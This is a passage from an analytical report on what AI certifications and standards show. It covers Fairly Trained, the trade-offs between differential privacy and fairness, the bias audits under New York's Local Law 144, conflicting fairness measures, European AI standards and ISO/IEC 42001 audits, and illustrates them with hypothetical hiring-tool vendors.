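The developer must also have a robust process for checking the rights to data before using it, and keep records of what went into each training run. The same rules apply to any outside model the developer builds on, and to any model that generated synthetic training data. Fairly Trained reviews the applicant's written submission, may ask for more information, and re-evaluates the certificate every year. The annual fee ranges from $500 for the smallest companies to $6,000 for those with revenue above $10 million.

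Fairly Trained's own rules limit what its certificate establishes. A licence from a record label or a stock-photo library counts as consent, so an individual musician may never have been asked. A certificate may also cover only part of a product. Fairly Trained's *Updating our individual model certification* gives the example of an image generator that combines three models, often trained on different data. According to RightsTech's *'Fairly Trained' debuts tougher standards for ethical AI certification* (2024), companies that have individual models certified must now tell users which elements are certified and which are not.

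Readers can easily take the label to mean more than this. In Fairly Trained's launch announcement, an executive at Universal Music Group welcomed it as a way to identify "responsible generative AI tools". The word "fairly" in the organisation's name refers to the treatment of creators, and none of the criteria concerns the people a model later affects. A model trained only on medical textbooks by authors who died in the nineteenth century would meet the data criterion but might recommend outdated treatments, such as mercury for syphilis. If Alder built its tool on a generative model trained only on Alder's own records of past hiring decisions, the model would also meet that criterion, but the tool could reproduce any prejudice in the records.

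The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary code for developers of models that can do many kinds of task. Developers who sign it make a commitment but do not receive certification. According to IBF Solutions, a product-safety consultancy, the code's copyright chapter gives guidance on meeting the obligations in Article 53 of the AI Act. Signatories undertake to maintain a copyright policy, respect machine-readable opt-outs when they collect material from the web, reduce the risk that their models reproduce protected works, and handle complaints from rightsholders.

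A developer could follow the Code and still fail Fairly Trained's test. Fairly Trained requires permission or some other clear right to use material before training on it, while the Code lets a developer collect lawfully accessible pages whose owners have not opted out. If a vendor says only that its model "respects copyright", a buyer cannot tell which standard the vendor means. Meeting either standard does not show that the model is accurate or that its uses are harmless.

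### Four ways for properties to be related

The counterexamples show that a certified property, A, does not imply a wider property, B, but a certificate for A may still be some evidence about B. We can distinguish four relations between A and B.

| Relation | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Implication | Every system with A also has B | A model that is differentially private with ε = 1 also meets the looser guarantee with ε = 2 |
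| Support | A makes B more likely or easier to achieve | Records of training data help engineers trace where a bias came from |
| Independence | Learning that a system has A gives no information about B | Whether a photographer gave permission, and whether the model recognises what is in the picture |
| Conflict | A makes B less likely or harder to achieve | Deleting users' requests at once makes it harder to investigate misuse |

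When one property guarantees another, the second is usually a looser version of the first. A security, privacy or copyright certificate therefore seldom guarantees that a system is fair. Much more often, one property supports another, making it more likely without guaranteeing it. Access controls, for example, make it harder for one disgruntled engineer to alter the hiring tool's rankings.

The table's example of conflict comes from a real product. SpaceXSI normally keeps the requests that developers send to its models for 30 days to investigate suspected abuse. If a customer switches on "zero data retention", the company never writes that customer's requests to disk. A law firm has good reason to want this, but if someone at the firm uses the model to plan a fraud, SpaceXSI will have no stored requests to examine.

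Privacy and fairness can support each other in one setting and conflict in another. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) mentions a 2012 definition of fairness that generalises differential privacy. Roughly, the definition requires similar people to receive similar treatment, just as differential privacy requires similar datasets to give similar results. Experiments have often found private models to be less fair, although this parallel might suggest they would be fairer.

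### Differential privacy and unequal accuracy

A neural network learns in many small steps. At each step, the training program takes a batch of examples and computes a gradient for each one, which is the change to the model that would reduce its error on that example. The usual method of private training shortens any gradient above a set length (clipping) and adds random noise to the sum of the gradients, so that no single example has much visible influence on the model.

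Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, showed that differentially private training reduces accuracy more on some kinds of data than on others. In one experiment, they trained a model to recognise handwritten digits, using about 6,000 examples of each digit except 8, which they cut from 5,851 examples to 500. Ordinary training gave 97% accuracy on the 8s and 99% on the 2s. With private training at ε = 6.23, accuracy was 77% on the 8s and 98% on the 2s.

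The model reached 93% on the 8s with either clipping or noise alone, so most of the damage came from the combination. A batch of 256 examples contained only two or three 8s. The model did poorly on them at first, which made their gradients long, and clipping shortened them. The noise was then about as large as what remained. There were enough 2s for their combined gradients to exceed the noise.

The pattern also appeared when the groups were people. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained a model to classify faces by gender, using 29,500 images of lighter-skinned people and 500 of darker-skinned people, and private training reduced accuracy more for the darker-skinned faces. A model that classified tweets as positive or negative lost more accuracy on tweets in African-American English, which made up 1,000 of its 61,000 examples. The digit experiment used ε = 6.23, where the worst-case factor is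 about 500, so its accuracy loss occurred even under a much weaker guarantee than ε = 1.

Demelius and colleagues review later studies which found that the effect can occur with only slight imbalances between groups, and can even affect an over-represented group if its data are more complex. One study also found that a very strict privacy budget can make a model fairer by making it more random, though it is then less accurate for everyone. In 2023 de Oliveira and co-authors found that the extra unfairness need not appear if training settings, such as the learning rate, are tuned for private training. Earlier researchers had reused settings that suited ordinary models.

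Demelius and colleagues tested this on six datasets at ε = 5. With the reused settings, private training lowered overall accuracy on all six and widened the accuracy gap between groups on four. Tuning narrowed the gap on two of those four and removed the harm on only one, a dataset about re-arrest. The effect on the gap also depended on the measure. On an income dataset, private training widened the gap in accuracy but not the gap in how well the model ranked high earners above low earners. Tuning can also leak information about the data through the chosen settings.

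Developers can train a model for both privacy and fairness. *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* (2026) reproduces results by Pannekoek and Spigler on the same kind of income data, at the very strict privacy setting of ε = 0.1. The ordinary model has 83.8% accuracy and a gap of 0.158 between two groups' rates of favourable predictions. The model trained for both privacy and fairness has 74.9% accuracy and a gap of 0.003. But roughly three quarters of the people in this dataset are low earners, so a program that predicted a low income for everybody would be about as accurate and have no gap.

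Private training has had mixed results in language models too. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned a model on Wikipedia articles it had not seen before, then had it write each article from its title and checked every claim against the original. For articles about AI, an average of 37.7% of claims were correct after ordinary training, compared with 33.8% after private training at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8. The drop at ε = 16 was not statistically significant. At ε = 8 the model did no better than one that had never been trained on the articles. It made false statements about what it had failed to learn rather than leaving it out. When people checked a sample of the better articles, they found support in the source for 54% of claims after ordinary training and 32% after private training at ε = 16.

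The evidence on stereotypes is slightly more favourable to privacy. *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (Tenorio, Bhaila and Wu, 2026) examines VaultGemma, a small language model trained with differential privacy from the start, at ε = 2. VaultGemma showed less preference for stereotyped sentences over alternatives than similar models trained without differential privacy. The improvement did not reliably extend to completing texts, answering questions or classifying people from tables of data. The study covered only one private model, so it is hard to say how general these results are.

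There is less evidence on the reverse question, whether making a model fairer exposes more of its training data. *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026) describes it as open. A buyer who is told that a model uses differential privacy should ask how accurate it is for each group, because an overall accuracy figure would not reveal a loss like the one on the 8s if the affected group were small.

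### The data needed to find bias

Privacy can also conflict with fairness during testing, since Alder cannot compare ethnic groups if it has avoided learning applicants' ethnicity. Demelius and colleagues note that two of the proposed ways to reduce the unequal effects of private training also require data on each person's group during training.

The GDPR puts stricter limits on data about ethnicity, religion, health, sexual orientation and some other subjects, but not on data about sex or age. A vendor may therefore find it easier to check whether its tool disadvantages women than whether it disadvantages Muslims. The AI Act allows some use of the restricted data to detect and correct bias. IBF Solutions reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 reintroduced the condition that such use be strictly necessary.

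This conflict is easier to manage than the one inside private training. A vendor could ask volunteers to state their ethnicity, store the answers separately from the job applications, let only a small testing team see the answers and delete them after the test. These privacy controls would support fairness, because people are more willing to answer if they trust the vendor with the information. But a privacy certificate doesn't show that the vendor ran such a test.

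### Security and privacy as necessary conditions

Security and privacy are still necessary for many kinds of safety. If an intruder can alter Alder's model or insert false records into its training data, last month's fairness test is weak evidence of how the model ranks applicants today. Privacy failures can also be safety failures, since an applicant who has fled a violent partner may be in danger if the address on her CV leaks. An employer who discovers that a vendor has neither security nor privacy should not consider that vendor further.

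The certificates are worth asking for because they cover conditions that a safe and ethical system must meet. But a necessary condition is informative mainly when a system fails it. Keeping intruders out of Alder removes one way for the tool to go wrong, but it can still go wrong without an intruder, as in the career-gap problem.

A system can also be fair without being secret. For example, a town council could publish a perfectly fair formula for allocating nursery places. How much a security or privacy certificate matters depends on the harm. A SOC 2 report that covers the tool is directly relevant evidence if the employer's main worry is that someone will steal the applicants' files, but if the worry is that the tool ranks people unfairly, the employer needs somebody to test the rankings.

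## Whether ethical requirements can be written as testable standards

An employer who wants somebody to test Alder's rankings for fairness has to say what result would count as unfair. Premise 3 assumes that the answer can be written as requirements an assessor can check. Some ethical requirements are easy to write this way. If a standard required that every rejected applicant be able to have a person review the decision, two auditors would probably agree on whether Alder complied. A requirement that the tool treat applicants fairly is much harder to check, but it is closer to what the employer wants to know.

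### What makes a requirement checkable

A standard for fire doors might require a door to hold back a fire for thirty minutes in a furnace heated in a set way. This gives the laboratory a quantity to measure, a method and a threshold. Two competent laboratories testing identical doors should also reach the same verdict. In *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, Gornet and Maxwell (2024) say that such thresholds are common in product safety but nearly impossible to set for AI systems, because test results depend heavily on the situation and the training data.

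A requirement does not need a number if assessors agree on what would satisfy it, as with the rule about review by a person. For fairness, all four elements are open to dispute. The quantity could be the share of each group that the tool selects, or how often it overlooks good candidates from each group. The method needs a set of applicants, and a result for graduates applying to a bank may not hold for people applying for warehouse jobs. Somebody also has to decide how large a difference is acceptable. Two assessors who disagree on any of these points can reach different verdicts on the same tool.

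Randomness also makes AI systems harder to test, whether or not the requirement is ethical. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) explains that the same model can give different outputs for the same input. A laboratory can suppress the variation by fixing the random numbers and the software versions, but then it is no longer testing the system as customers use it. The paper proposes counting a test as reproducible if the measured property stays stable under controlled variation, even when individual outputs change. For example, a laboratory could have the hiring tool rank the same five hundred applicants thirty times and report how much the gap between men and women varied from run to run. This seems a workable way to handle randomness, but a reproducible test can still measure the wrong thing.

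### Construct validity

Construct validity is the extent to which a measure captures the thing it is named for. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers wanted to test for things like personality that nobody can observe directly. A personality test has low construct validity if its scores mostly reflect something else, such as how well people read.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined how well AI benchmarks measure what they are meant to measure. A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models on a quality such as reasoning or safety. Twenty-nine experts reviewed 445 articles that had introduced benchmarks for language models at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. About 78% of the articles defined what they were measuring, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested. Contested definitions were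 common in benchmarks for models' alignment with human values, and the review gives "harmlessness" as an example. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence that their benchmark was valid, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing results.

A benchmark can have flaws that are easy to miss. Bean and colleagues mention tests built from a mathematics exam that students sit without a calculator. The examiners chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score would not predict how it handles larger numbers. A fairness test for a CV-screening tool could fail in the same way if its sample CVs were all tidy and complete, because the tool might go wrong mainly on CVs with gaps or foreign qualifications.

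The review also provides a small test of how well assessors agree. Two reviewers independently answered the same 30 questions about each of 46 articles. Their agreement averaged 0.524, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The reviewers were specialists who shared a list of questions and only had to describe published articles. Auditors judging whether a hiring tool is fair, with less guidance, might well agree less often. Standards bodies can take more care than people writing conference papers, but they choose from the same measures.

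Safety standards can also have poor construct validity, even when everyone agrees on what they should measure. *From trustworthy AI to technical standards* (Gornet, 2025), a doctoral thesis, describes a dispute over a European standard for measuring how much radio energy a mobile phone deposits in the body. The standard allowed laboratories to hold the phone up to 25 mm away, although people usually carry phones within 5 mm. France objected in 2014, and its frequencies agency took measurements that supported the objection. The European Commission attached a warning that the distance should be no more than a few millimetres.

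### The impact ratio in New York

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* turned an ethical concern about AI into a compulsory test. Employers may not use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has carried out a "bias audit" within the past year, and they must publish a summary of the results. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing the law in July 2023.

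The central quantity is the impact ratio, which DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023) sets out. For a tool that selects applicants, the auditor works out the share that it selects from each group and compares this with the group that does best:

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of the group}}{\text{selection rate of the most selected group}}$$

Suppose 400 men and 300 women apply for jobs at a New York company. The tool selects 120 of the men, or 30%, and 78 of the women, or 26%. The impact ratio for women is 0.26 divided by 0.30, or 0.87. US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a guideline called the four-fifths rule. The tool looks acceptable by that guideline.

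Of the same 700 people, the tool selected 20 of the 200 applicants over 40 (10%) and 178 of the 500 younger ones (35.6%). The impact ratio for the older group is 0.28, far below four-fifths. The required audit does not include this figure, because it covers only sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of these. For this reason, *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of the law's first months, uses the term "disparate impact" audit instead of "bias audit".

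Auditors may add age, since DCWP describes its requirements as a minimum. But in *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all 116 audits they could find from the law's first sixteen months, and nearly all covered only the required categories. The paper cites earlier research that found industry lobbying had contributed to the law's lack of attention to age, disability and pregnancy.

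For tools that score applicants, as Alder's does, the law uses a different rate, the share of each group that scores above the median. But if an employer interviews only the top 20 of 500 applicants, that rate doesn't measure who gets an interview. Suppose 250 men and 250 women apply, and 125 of each score in the top half, but the top 20 consists of 18 men and 2 women. The audit would report an impact ratio of 1.00 for women, which indicates parity, although their ratio for interviews would be 0.11.

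Before New York City finalized its rules, one commenter cited the professional standards for psychological testing and argued that fairness is too complex to reduce to an impact ratio (*Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools*). The commenter wanted auditors to consider whether the scores are valid, meaning whether they predict how well people do the job. This criticism is fair because a useless tool that ranked applicants at random would have impact ratios close to 1 in any large sample.

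### No pass mark, and weak enforcement

The law sets no threshold. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) states that the law requires no specific action based on an audit's results, even if they suggest a disparate impact. Other laws against discrimination still apply. So a claim to have had a bias audit means that somebody calculated the ratios, whatever they were. Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% of the audits reported at least one ratio below 0.8. They also found one auditor that declared whether tools had "passed", but no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

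Auditors disagreed even about the calculation. An impact ratio compares each group with the most selected group, so by definition it cannot be higher than 1. Yet 54% of the audits contained at least one ratio above 1, generally because auditors differed on which groups could serve as the comparison. The rules are much less specific about the data. In a few cases auditors had no real applicants to study and used test data instead, which the law allows. At least one audit relied on scores from a random number generator.

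Missing data caused a larger problem. In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown, and the city does not let auditors infer it. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far this could change the results. A group's selection rate is lowest if all the missing applicants belong to that group and the tool rejected them all, and highest if it selected them all. Suppose another 100 people in the New York example did not state their sex. If all were women and the tool rejected them, it would have selected 78 of 400 women, and the impact ratio would fall from 0.87 to 0.65. If it selected them all, the ratio would rise to 1.48. Across the audits that disclosed how many people were missing, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 under the worst assumption, compared with 28% if the missing people resembled the others.

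The New York State Comptroller reviewed DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases in the same audits. The staff also made test calls to the city's complaints line, and 75% of them never reached DCWP. The agency has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

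The gap between 1 and 17 shows that a formula is not enough to make assessors agree. It does not prove that the requirement is impossible to check, because DCWP had not followed its own procedures or consulted the city's technology office. It is also unclear how many employers ignore the law. The law applies only if the tool's output outweighs every other criterion or replaces or overrules human judgement, and employers largely decide for themselves whether their use of a tool meets that test. A company with no published audit may therefore be breaking the law or may not be covered by it.

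The law has still had some value. Before 2023, the public had almost no figures on how commercial hiring tools treat different groups, and some of the figures published since are unflattering. The audits are useful if readers treat them as a few measurements and consider what is missing. The law has never required companies to prove that their software "isn't sexist or racist", although some news outlets introduced it that way.

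### Fairness measures that conflict

A better law might add age, use the real cut-off and set a pass mark. Its drafters would still have to choose among measures of fairness, because in most real cases a tool cannot satisfy all the common ones. Gornet and Maxwell cite a 2017 paper by the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova on this point.

Suppose 100 northerners and 100 southerners apply for jobs, and 50 of the northerners and 20 of the southerners would do the job well. These shares, called base rates, may differ for unjust reasons, such as worse schools in the south, but the tool assesses the applicants as they are. It selects 50 northerners, of whom 40 are suitable, and 20 southerners, of whom 16 are suitable. The last two columns show what happens if the vendor keeps the northern results fixed and changes the southern ones.

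| Measure | North | South at first | South, with equal false selections | South, with equal numbers selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants selected out of 100 | 50 | 20 | 32 | 50 |
| Suitable applicants whom the tool selects | 80% | 80% | 80% | 100% at best |
| Selected applicants who are suitable | 80% | 80% | 50% | 40% at best |
| Unsuitable applicants whom the tool selects | 20% | 5% | 20% | 37.5% at best |

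At first the tool is fair in two respects. Suitable applicants have the same chance of being selected in either group, and the share of selected applicants who are suitable is also the same. But an unsuitable northerner is four times as likely to be selected as an unsuitable southerner, and the impact ratio for southerners is 0.40. If the vendor makes unsuitable applicants equally likely to be selected in both groups, only half of the selected southerners are suitable. If the tool selects 50 people from each group, at least 30 of the selected southerners will be unsuitable.

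Better engineering cannot remove the conflict, which follows from arithmetic. Let p be a group's base rate, t the share of its suitable applicants that the tool selects, and v the share of its selected applicants who are suitable. The share of unsuitable applicants whom the tool selects is then

$$f = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-v}{v} \cdot t.$$

If t and v are the same for both groups but p is not, f must differ unless the tool makes no false selections. A perfect tool would select exactly the 50 suitable northerners and the 20 suitable southerners, which would make all three percentages the same for both groups. Its impact ratio would still be 0.40, well below four-fifths.

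This conflict was behind a dispute over COMPAS, software that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica showed that, among people who did not reoffend, black defendants were more likely than white defendants to have been labelled high-risk. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a given score meant about the same probability of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. ProPublica and Northpointe were both correct, but they used different measures of fairness. Gornet and Maxwell conclude that a technical definition of fairness can hide the kind of choice that lawmakers and judges normally make.

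Gornet and Maxwell find a similar choice of measures in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's tests of facial recognition. Some measures compare the group with the most errors to the group with the fewest, and others average over all groups. Averages are more stable, but they can hide a high error rate in one group. If the error rates for four groups are 1%, 1%, 1% and 9%, the average is 3%, the same as for a system with 3% errors in every group. A vendor allowed to choose the measure will presumably choose the one that makes its system look best, and Gornet and Maxwell expect a standard to make this worse by lending authority to every measure it lists.

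Some measures may still be better than others, even though they conflict. In hiring, many people would say that a suitable applicant's chance of being selected matters more than an unsuitable applicant's. The measures also do not help if the records of who is "suitable" are wrong. If those records come from managers who underrated southern staff, the true base rates might be equal, and the tool that looked fair in two respects would be unfair in both. An auditor can check any of these percentages once somebody has chosen the measure and the records, but that choice needs reasons that the check cannot provide.

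### Standards for choosing values

Some standards leave the choice of values to the developer and regulate how the developer makes it. The best-known ones come from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association. IEEE 7000, published in 2021, sets out a process for addressing ethical concerns during system design. The developer identifies the people the system will affect, finds out which values matter to them, ranks those values, and turns them into requirements that engineers can trace through the design.

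If Alder followed it, its staff might talk to applicants with career gaps and learn that they want a chance to explain the gap. The value behind this, perhaps "being heard", is too vague to audit, but Alder could derive a requirement from it, such as "the form lets applicants explain any gap, and a recruiter sees the explanation before rejecting them". An auditor could check that in an afternoon. Much of ethics can be written into a standard this way, as concrete rules derived from values.

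The weakness is in how the requirements are derived. Birch could follow the same process, talk mainly to recruiters, rank speed above being heard, and still conform to IEEE 7000. The standard makes the reasoning visible, which helps critics, but it does not determine the conclusion.

IEEE CertifAIEd, the association's certification programme, goes further by supplying its own criteria for transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. A buyer can therefore learn more about a system's ethics from this certificate than from one for information security. The buyer would still have to ask which of the conflicting measures of bias the assessor used, for which groups, and at what threshold.

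### Fundamental rights in European standards

The EU's AI Act is meant to protect fundamental rights, such as non-discrimination, as well as health and safety. Like EU product safety law, it states general requirements and leaves standards bodies to fill in the detail. A provider who meets a standard that the EU has officially cited is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, is responsible for developing the standards.

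Gornet and Maxwell argue that standards cannot certify respect for rights. Whether a practice violates a right depends on its context, and a judge makes the final decision. If a police force and a supermarket used the same face-matching software with the same error rate, a court could accept one use and forbid the other as disproportionate to its purpose. A numerical limit on unfairness would also permit a certain level of discrimination, and companies could stop improving once they were "fair enough". They add that the bodies that would set the limit are private and mostly led by industry, and that people affected by AI systems have no role in them.

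This objection is strong against thresholds that settle whether a company has complied, but weaker against thresholds that trigger an investigation. The American four-fifths rule also sets a numerical threshold for discrimination, but the agency that uses it calls it "merely a rule of thumb". A ratio of selection rates below 0.8 is a reason to look more closely, and a ratio above it does not protect an employer who discriminates. In a European standard with legal weight, a similar number would come much closer to being permission.

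Bisconti and Galisai defend the standards, but they do not defend general thresholds either. They point out that an error rate that is tolerable in moderating social media posts would be unacceptable in diagnosing disease, so no standard for AI in general can set performance limits for every sector. They propose two layers of standards. General standards would specify what every provider must do, what evidence it must keep and which families of tests it must use, while separate standards for each sector would set the performance limits. A standard for hospital triage, for example, could require a minimum rate of detecting serious cases, and confidence estimates that are equally reliable for different groups of patients. They argue that without such standards, every provider would invent its own proof of adequacy, and assessors could hardly compare cases.

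Gornet and Maxwell agree with Bisconti and Galisai that standards should define measures, supply a common vocabulary and describe how to assess risks, so that regulators and judges get comparable information. They disagree about who may decide that a remaining risk to rights is acceptable. Gornet and Maxwell say it must be a regulator or a court, while Bisconti and Galisai would let sector standards set at least some of the limits. Letting standards set these limits is easier to accept in medicine, where regulators have long experience of weighing missed diagnoses against false alarms, than in hiring, where people disagree about what the tool should equalize between groups.

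The sector standards may also be slow to appear. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), a paper on robustness testing under the AI Act, cites a report by the Commission's research centre that recommends a small number of general requirements, with sector-specific ones only where strictly necessary. If standards bodies follow that advice, there will be few sector standards, which are where the thresholds are supposed to be set. The problem extends beyond rights. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) finds a general lack of scientific consensus on acceptable error rates, and adds that European standards bodies typically avoid hard normative questions.

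For her thesis, Gornet interviewed members of the JTC 21 committee and found that the AI Act's emphasis on ethics and fundamental rights confused many of these technical specialists, who were also under pressure to deliver on time. Large companies could send teams, while academics and civil society groups struggled to find the time and money to take part. In her view, standards bodies avoid the hard choices by keeping their texts general, so the standards repeat the ethics charters they were supposed to make precise. She proposes standards for particular uses, a position close to Bisconti and Galisai's.

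The documents published so far fit this description fairly well. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announces the first standard written for the AI Act, a standard on providers' quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a May draft, is more relevant to the dispute because it covers risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety. It requires providers to set objective criteria for which risks are acceptable, but it "does not specify acceptable risk levels". An annex discusses how to set such criteria for interference with rights, but it is informative, so it contains no binding requirements.

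Under such a standard, Alder could choose to withdraw its tool if any group's impact ratio fell below 0.8, and Birch could set its threshold at 0.5. An auditor could confirm that each had set a criterion and kept to it, much as an accountant checks a SOC 2 client against the client's own objectives. The draft puts some pressure on Birch, because providers must take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art, and a regulator could challenge a criterion that looked indefensible. Still, the criteria would be more useful to a buyer than the certificate.

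The certification company Nemko writes that proportionality, fairness and social acceptability cannot always be reduced to technical thresholds, and that standards alone therefore cannot fully guarantee respect for rights. Its position is notable because certifiers have reason to claim that standards are sufficient.

In January 2026 the standards bodies began to address the complaint that they lack expertise. CEN-CENELEC's *CEN and CENELEC sign a Memorandum of Understanding with FRA* (2026) describes an agreement that lets the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights join discussions in JTC 21 and submit contributions. The agreement runs for an initial three years and is reviewed each year. The agency's advice could improve the standards considerably, for example by identifying affected groups that engineers had overlooked. The objection about legitimacy remains, because the agency only advises and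 the standards bodies still write the text.

The Commission may write its own specifications if it finds that the standards do not adequately address fundamental rights, and a member state may formally object to a standard, as France did over mobile phones. Gornet knows of no successful objection on grounds of fundamental rights and thinks one unlikely. France could show that laboratories were testing phones at the wrong distance, but a government objecting to a fairness standard would first have to convince other governments that the standard should measure a particular kind of fairness.

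## What certifying an organisation's processes says about its AI systems

Providers setting their own criteria would matter less if companies with good procedures always built good tools. Premise 4 is a similar assumption, that a process certified by an assessor yields safe and fair systems. The best tests of it are ISO/IEC 42001, which covers AI management systems, and EN 18286, which covers quality management at companies that provide high-risk systems under the AI Act. Both deal with harm to people as well as with data and intruders, so they come closer to a general claim about AI than any security or privacy standard does.

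### What ISO/IEC 42001 asks of an organisation

ISO/IEC 42001 has the same structure as ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 27001. Its requirements are in clauses 4 to 10, and *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) describes them as a cycle of planning, doing, checking and acting on the results. The last column of the table below shows an imagined audit of Alder, the vendor whose certificates cover its hiring tool.

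| Clause | What the organisation must do | What an auditor might look at |
|---|---|---|
| 4, Context | Identify the issues and people that matter to its AI work, and set the scope | Whether Alder lists applicants as an interested party, or only employers |
| 5, Leadership | Adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities | Who has the authority to hold back a new model |
| 6, Planning | Assess risks and impacts, decide how to treat them, set objectives | The risk register and the impact assessment for the tool |
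| 7, Support | Provide resources and competent staff, plan communication, control documents | Training records of the people who test the rankings |
| 8, Operation | Carry out the plans and repeat the assessments | The file on a recent retraining |
| 9, Performance evaluation | Monitor results, audit itself, hold management reviews | Minutes of a meeting where managers discussed error rates |
| 10, Improvement | Correct faults and deal with their causes | What Alder did after a customer complained |

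Annex A adds 38 controls under nine objectives, on subjects such as the system's life cycle, data, information for users, and relations with suppliers. The organisation compares the controls it needs with this list and records its choices in a Statement of Applicability, as under ISO/IEC 27001. Some controls concern the AI system more directly. One requires the organisation to define how it will verify and validate its systems, and by what criteria. Another requires it to set data quality requirements and make sure its data meet them. In both cases, the organisation must set the criteria itself. Annex C lists sources of risk for organisations to consider, including model drift, in which a model becomes less accurate as conditions move away from its training data, but it sets no limit on drift.

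Clause 6 requires a risk assessment of what could keep the organisation from meeting its AI objectives. Dhiman explains that the organisation must also carry out an AI system impact assessment if a system could have a high impact on individuals, groups or society. For a hiring tool, the impact assessment is more informative, because wrongly rejecting a good applicant harms the applicant but may not harm Alder. ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, gives guidance on whom to consider in such an assessment, which uses and misuses to foresee, and how to record the findings. It contains recommendations but no requirements, so a certifier cannot certify anyone against it.

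ISO/IEC 42006, also from 2025, adds rules for certifiers on matters such as the competence of auditors, as ISO/IEC 27006-1 does in information security. Better auditors make it more likely that a certificate is true, which is premise 6. They do little to support premise 4, because they still assess the management system.

### What an auditor sees

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate typically lasts three years, and the auditors return each year for a surveillance audit. In the first audit they review the organisation's documents and then check a sample of records to see whether staff follow those documents.

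Suppose Alder has retrained its model six times in the past two years. The auditor might pick two of these retrainings and ask for the risk assessment, test report and approval for each. If all three exist, the results meet Alder's criteria and the right manager signed, Alder conforms on this point. The auditor would not normally run any CVs through the tool. If Alder's testers never thought of career gaps, their report will not mention the problem, and the audit is unlikely to find it.

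*CEDAR-42001* gives some figures on how much of an audit concerns the AI system. It breaks clauses 4 to 10 of the standard into 159 separate requirements and applies them to Meridian Robotics, an invented company that builds and runs mobile robots. Of the 159 findings, 127 concerned the company's governance, and only 32 concerned some part of the robots or their operation, such as the sensors, communications, control software or human supervisors. One analyst drew up the list of requirements, and another might have divided the standard differently, but only a very different division would reverse the proportion.

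Meridian conformed on 143 of the 159 requirements, but the paper also rates how well it carries out each practice. On a scale from 0 to 4, Meridian averaged 2.78 for keeping traceable evidence and 2.72 for putting practices into operation, but only 1.86 for monitoring them and 1.65 for coordinating them across the company and its robots. The paper counts a practice as "high assurance" if it averages at least 2.5 for monitoring, improvement and coordination. Of the 143 conforming practices, 49 (34.3%) reached that level. Other definitions of high assurance gave figures from 22.4% to 46.2%.

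The research team both wrote and graded Meridian's records, so these percentages are not estimates for real companies. A real certifier would also have made Meridian correct its seven major nonconformities before issuing a certificate. The exercise still illustrates how uneven a company's care can be. Meridian had an independent emergency-stop system and had validated its robots' stopping distances. But nobody monitored how its AI models performed in service, and the scope of its management system excluded the robots' communication network, which carried the stop messages.

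### Conforming to different limits

According to Dhiman, ISO/IEC 42001 leaves the definition of high or unacceptable risk to context, contract or law. An organisation must set criteria for the risks it will accept and apply them consistently. Two certified companies may therefore accept different harms, as they could under the draft European standard on risk management.

Suppose Alder's and Birch's tools each wrongly reject 30 of every 1,000 suitable applicants who have a career gap. Alder has set its limit at 10, so it must retrain the model or fix the problem another way. Birch has set its limit at 50, so a manager accepts the risk and the tool stays on sale. If Birch now has a certificate whose scope includes the tool, both companies could conform to the standard.

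A third vendor, Rowan, also has a limit of 10 and has brought its rate down to 5, but its engineers worked informally and kept no test report, so an auditor would record a nonconformity. Rowan's tool disadvantages people with career gaps the least of the three, yet Rowan has the worst audit result. An employer could not learn this from the certificates, but it could ask each vendor for its limit and latest rate.

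The standard does limit Birch's freedom. It requires Birch to take account of the law and to consider the consequences for applicants, and an auditor could object if Birch left those consequences out of its assessment. But if an auditor thinks that 50 is too many, the standard contains no number to support that objection. The drafters had a reason for this, since hospitals, banks and makers of video games all use ISO/IEC 42001, but it means a buyer cannot learn from the certificate how much harm the vendor tolerates.

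### The Cruise crash

In October 2023, in San Francisco, another vehicle struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi hit her and stopped, then began a programmed manoeuvre to pull over while she was still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. *CEDAR-42001* uses the public record of the crash to see how well the requirements of ISO/IEC 42001 capture what went wrong.

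Cruise had no ISO/IEC 42001 certificate at the time, because the standard came out two months later. The case therefore cannot show whether certified companies avoid such accidents. It is more useful for working out which faults a process auditor would probably have noticed.

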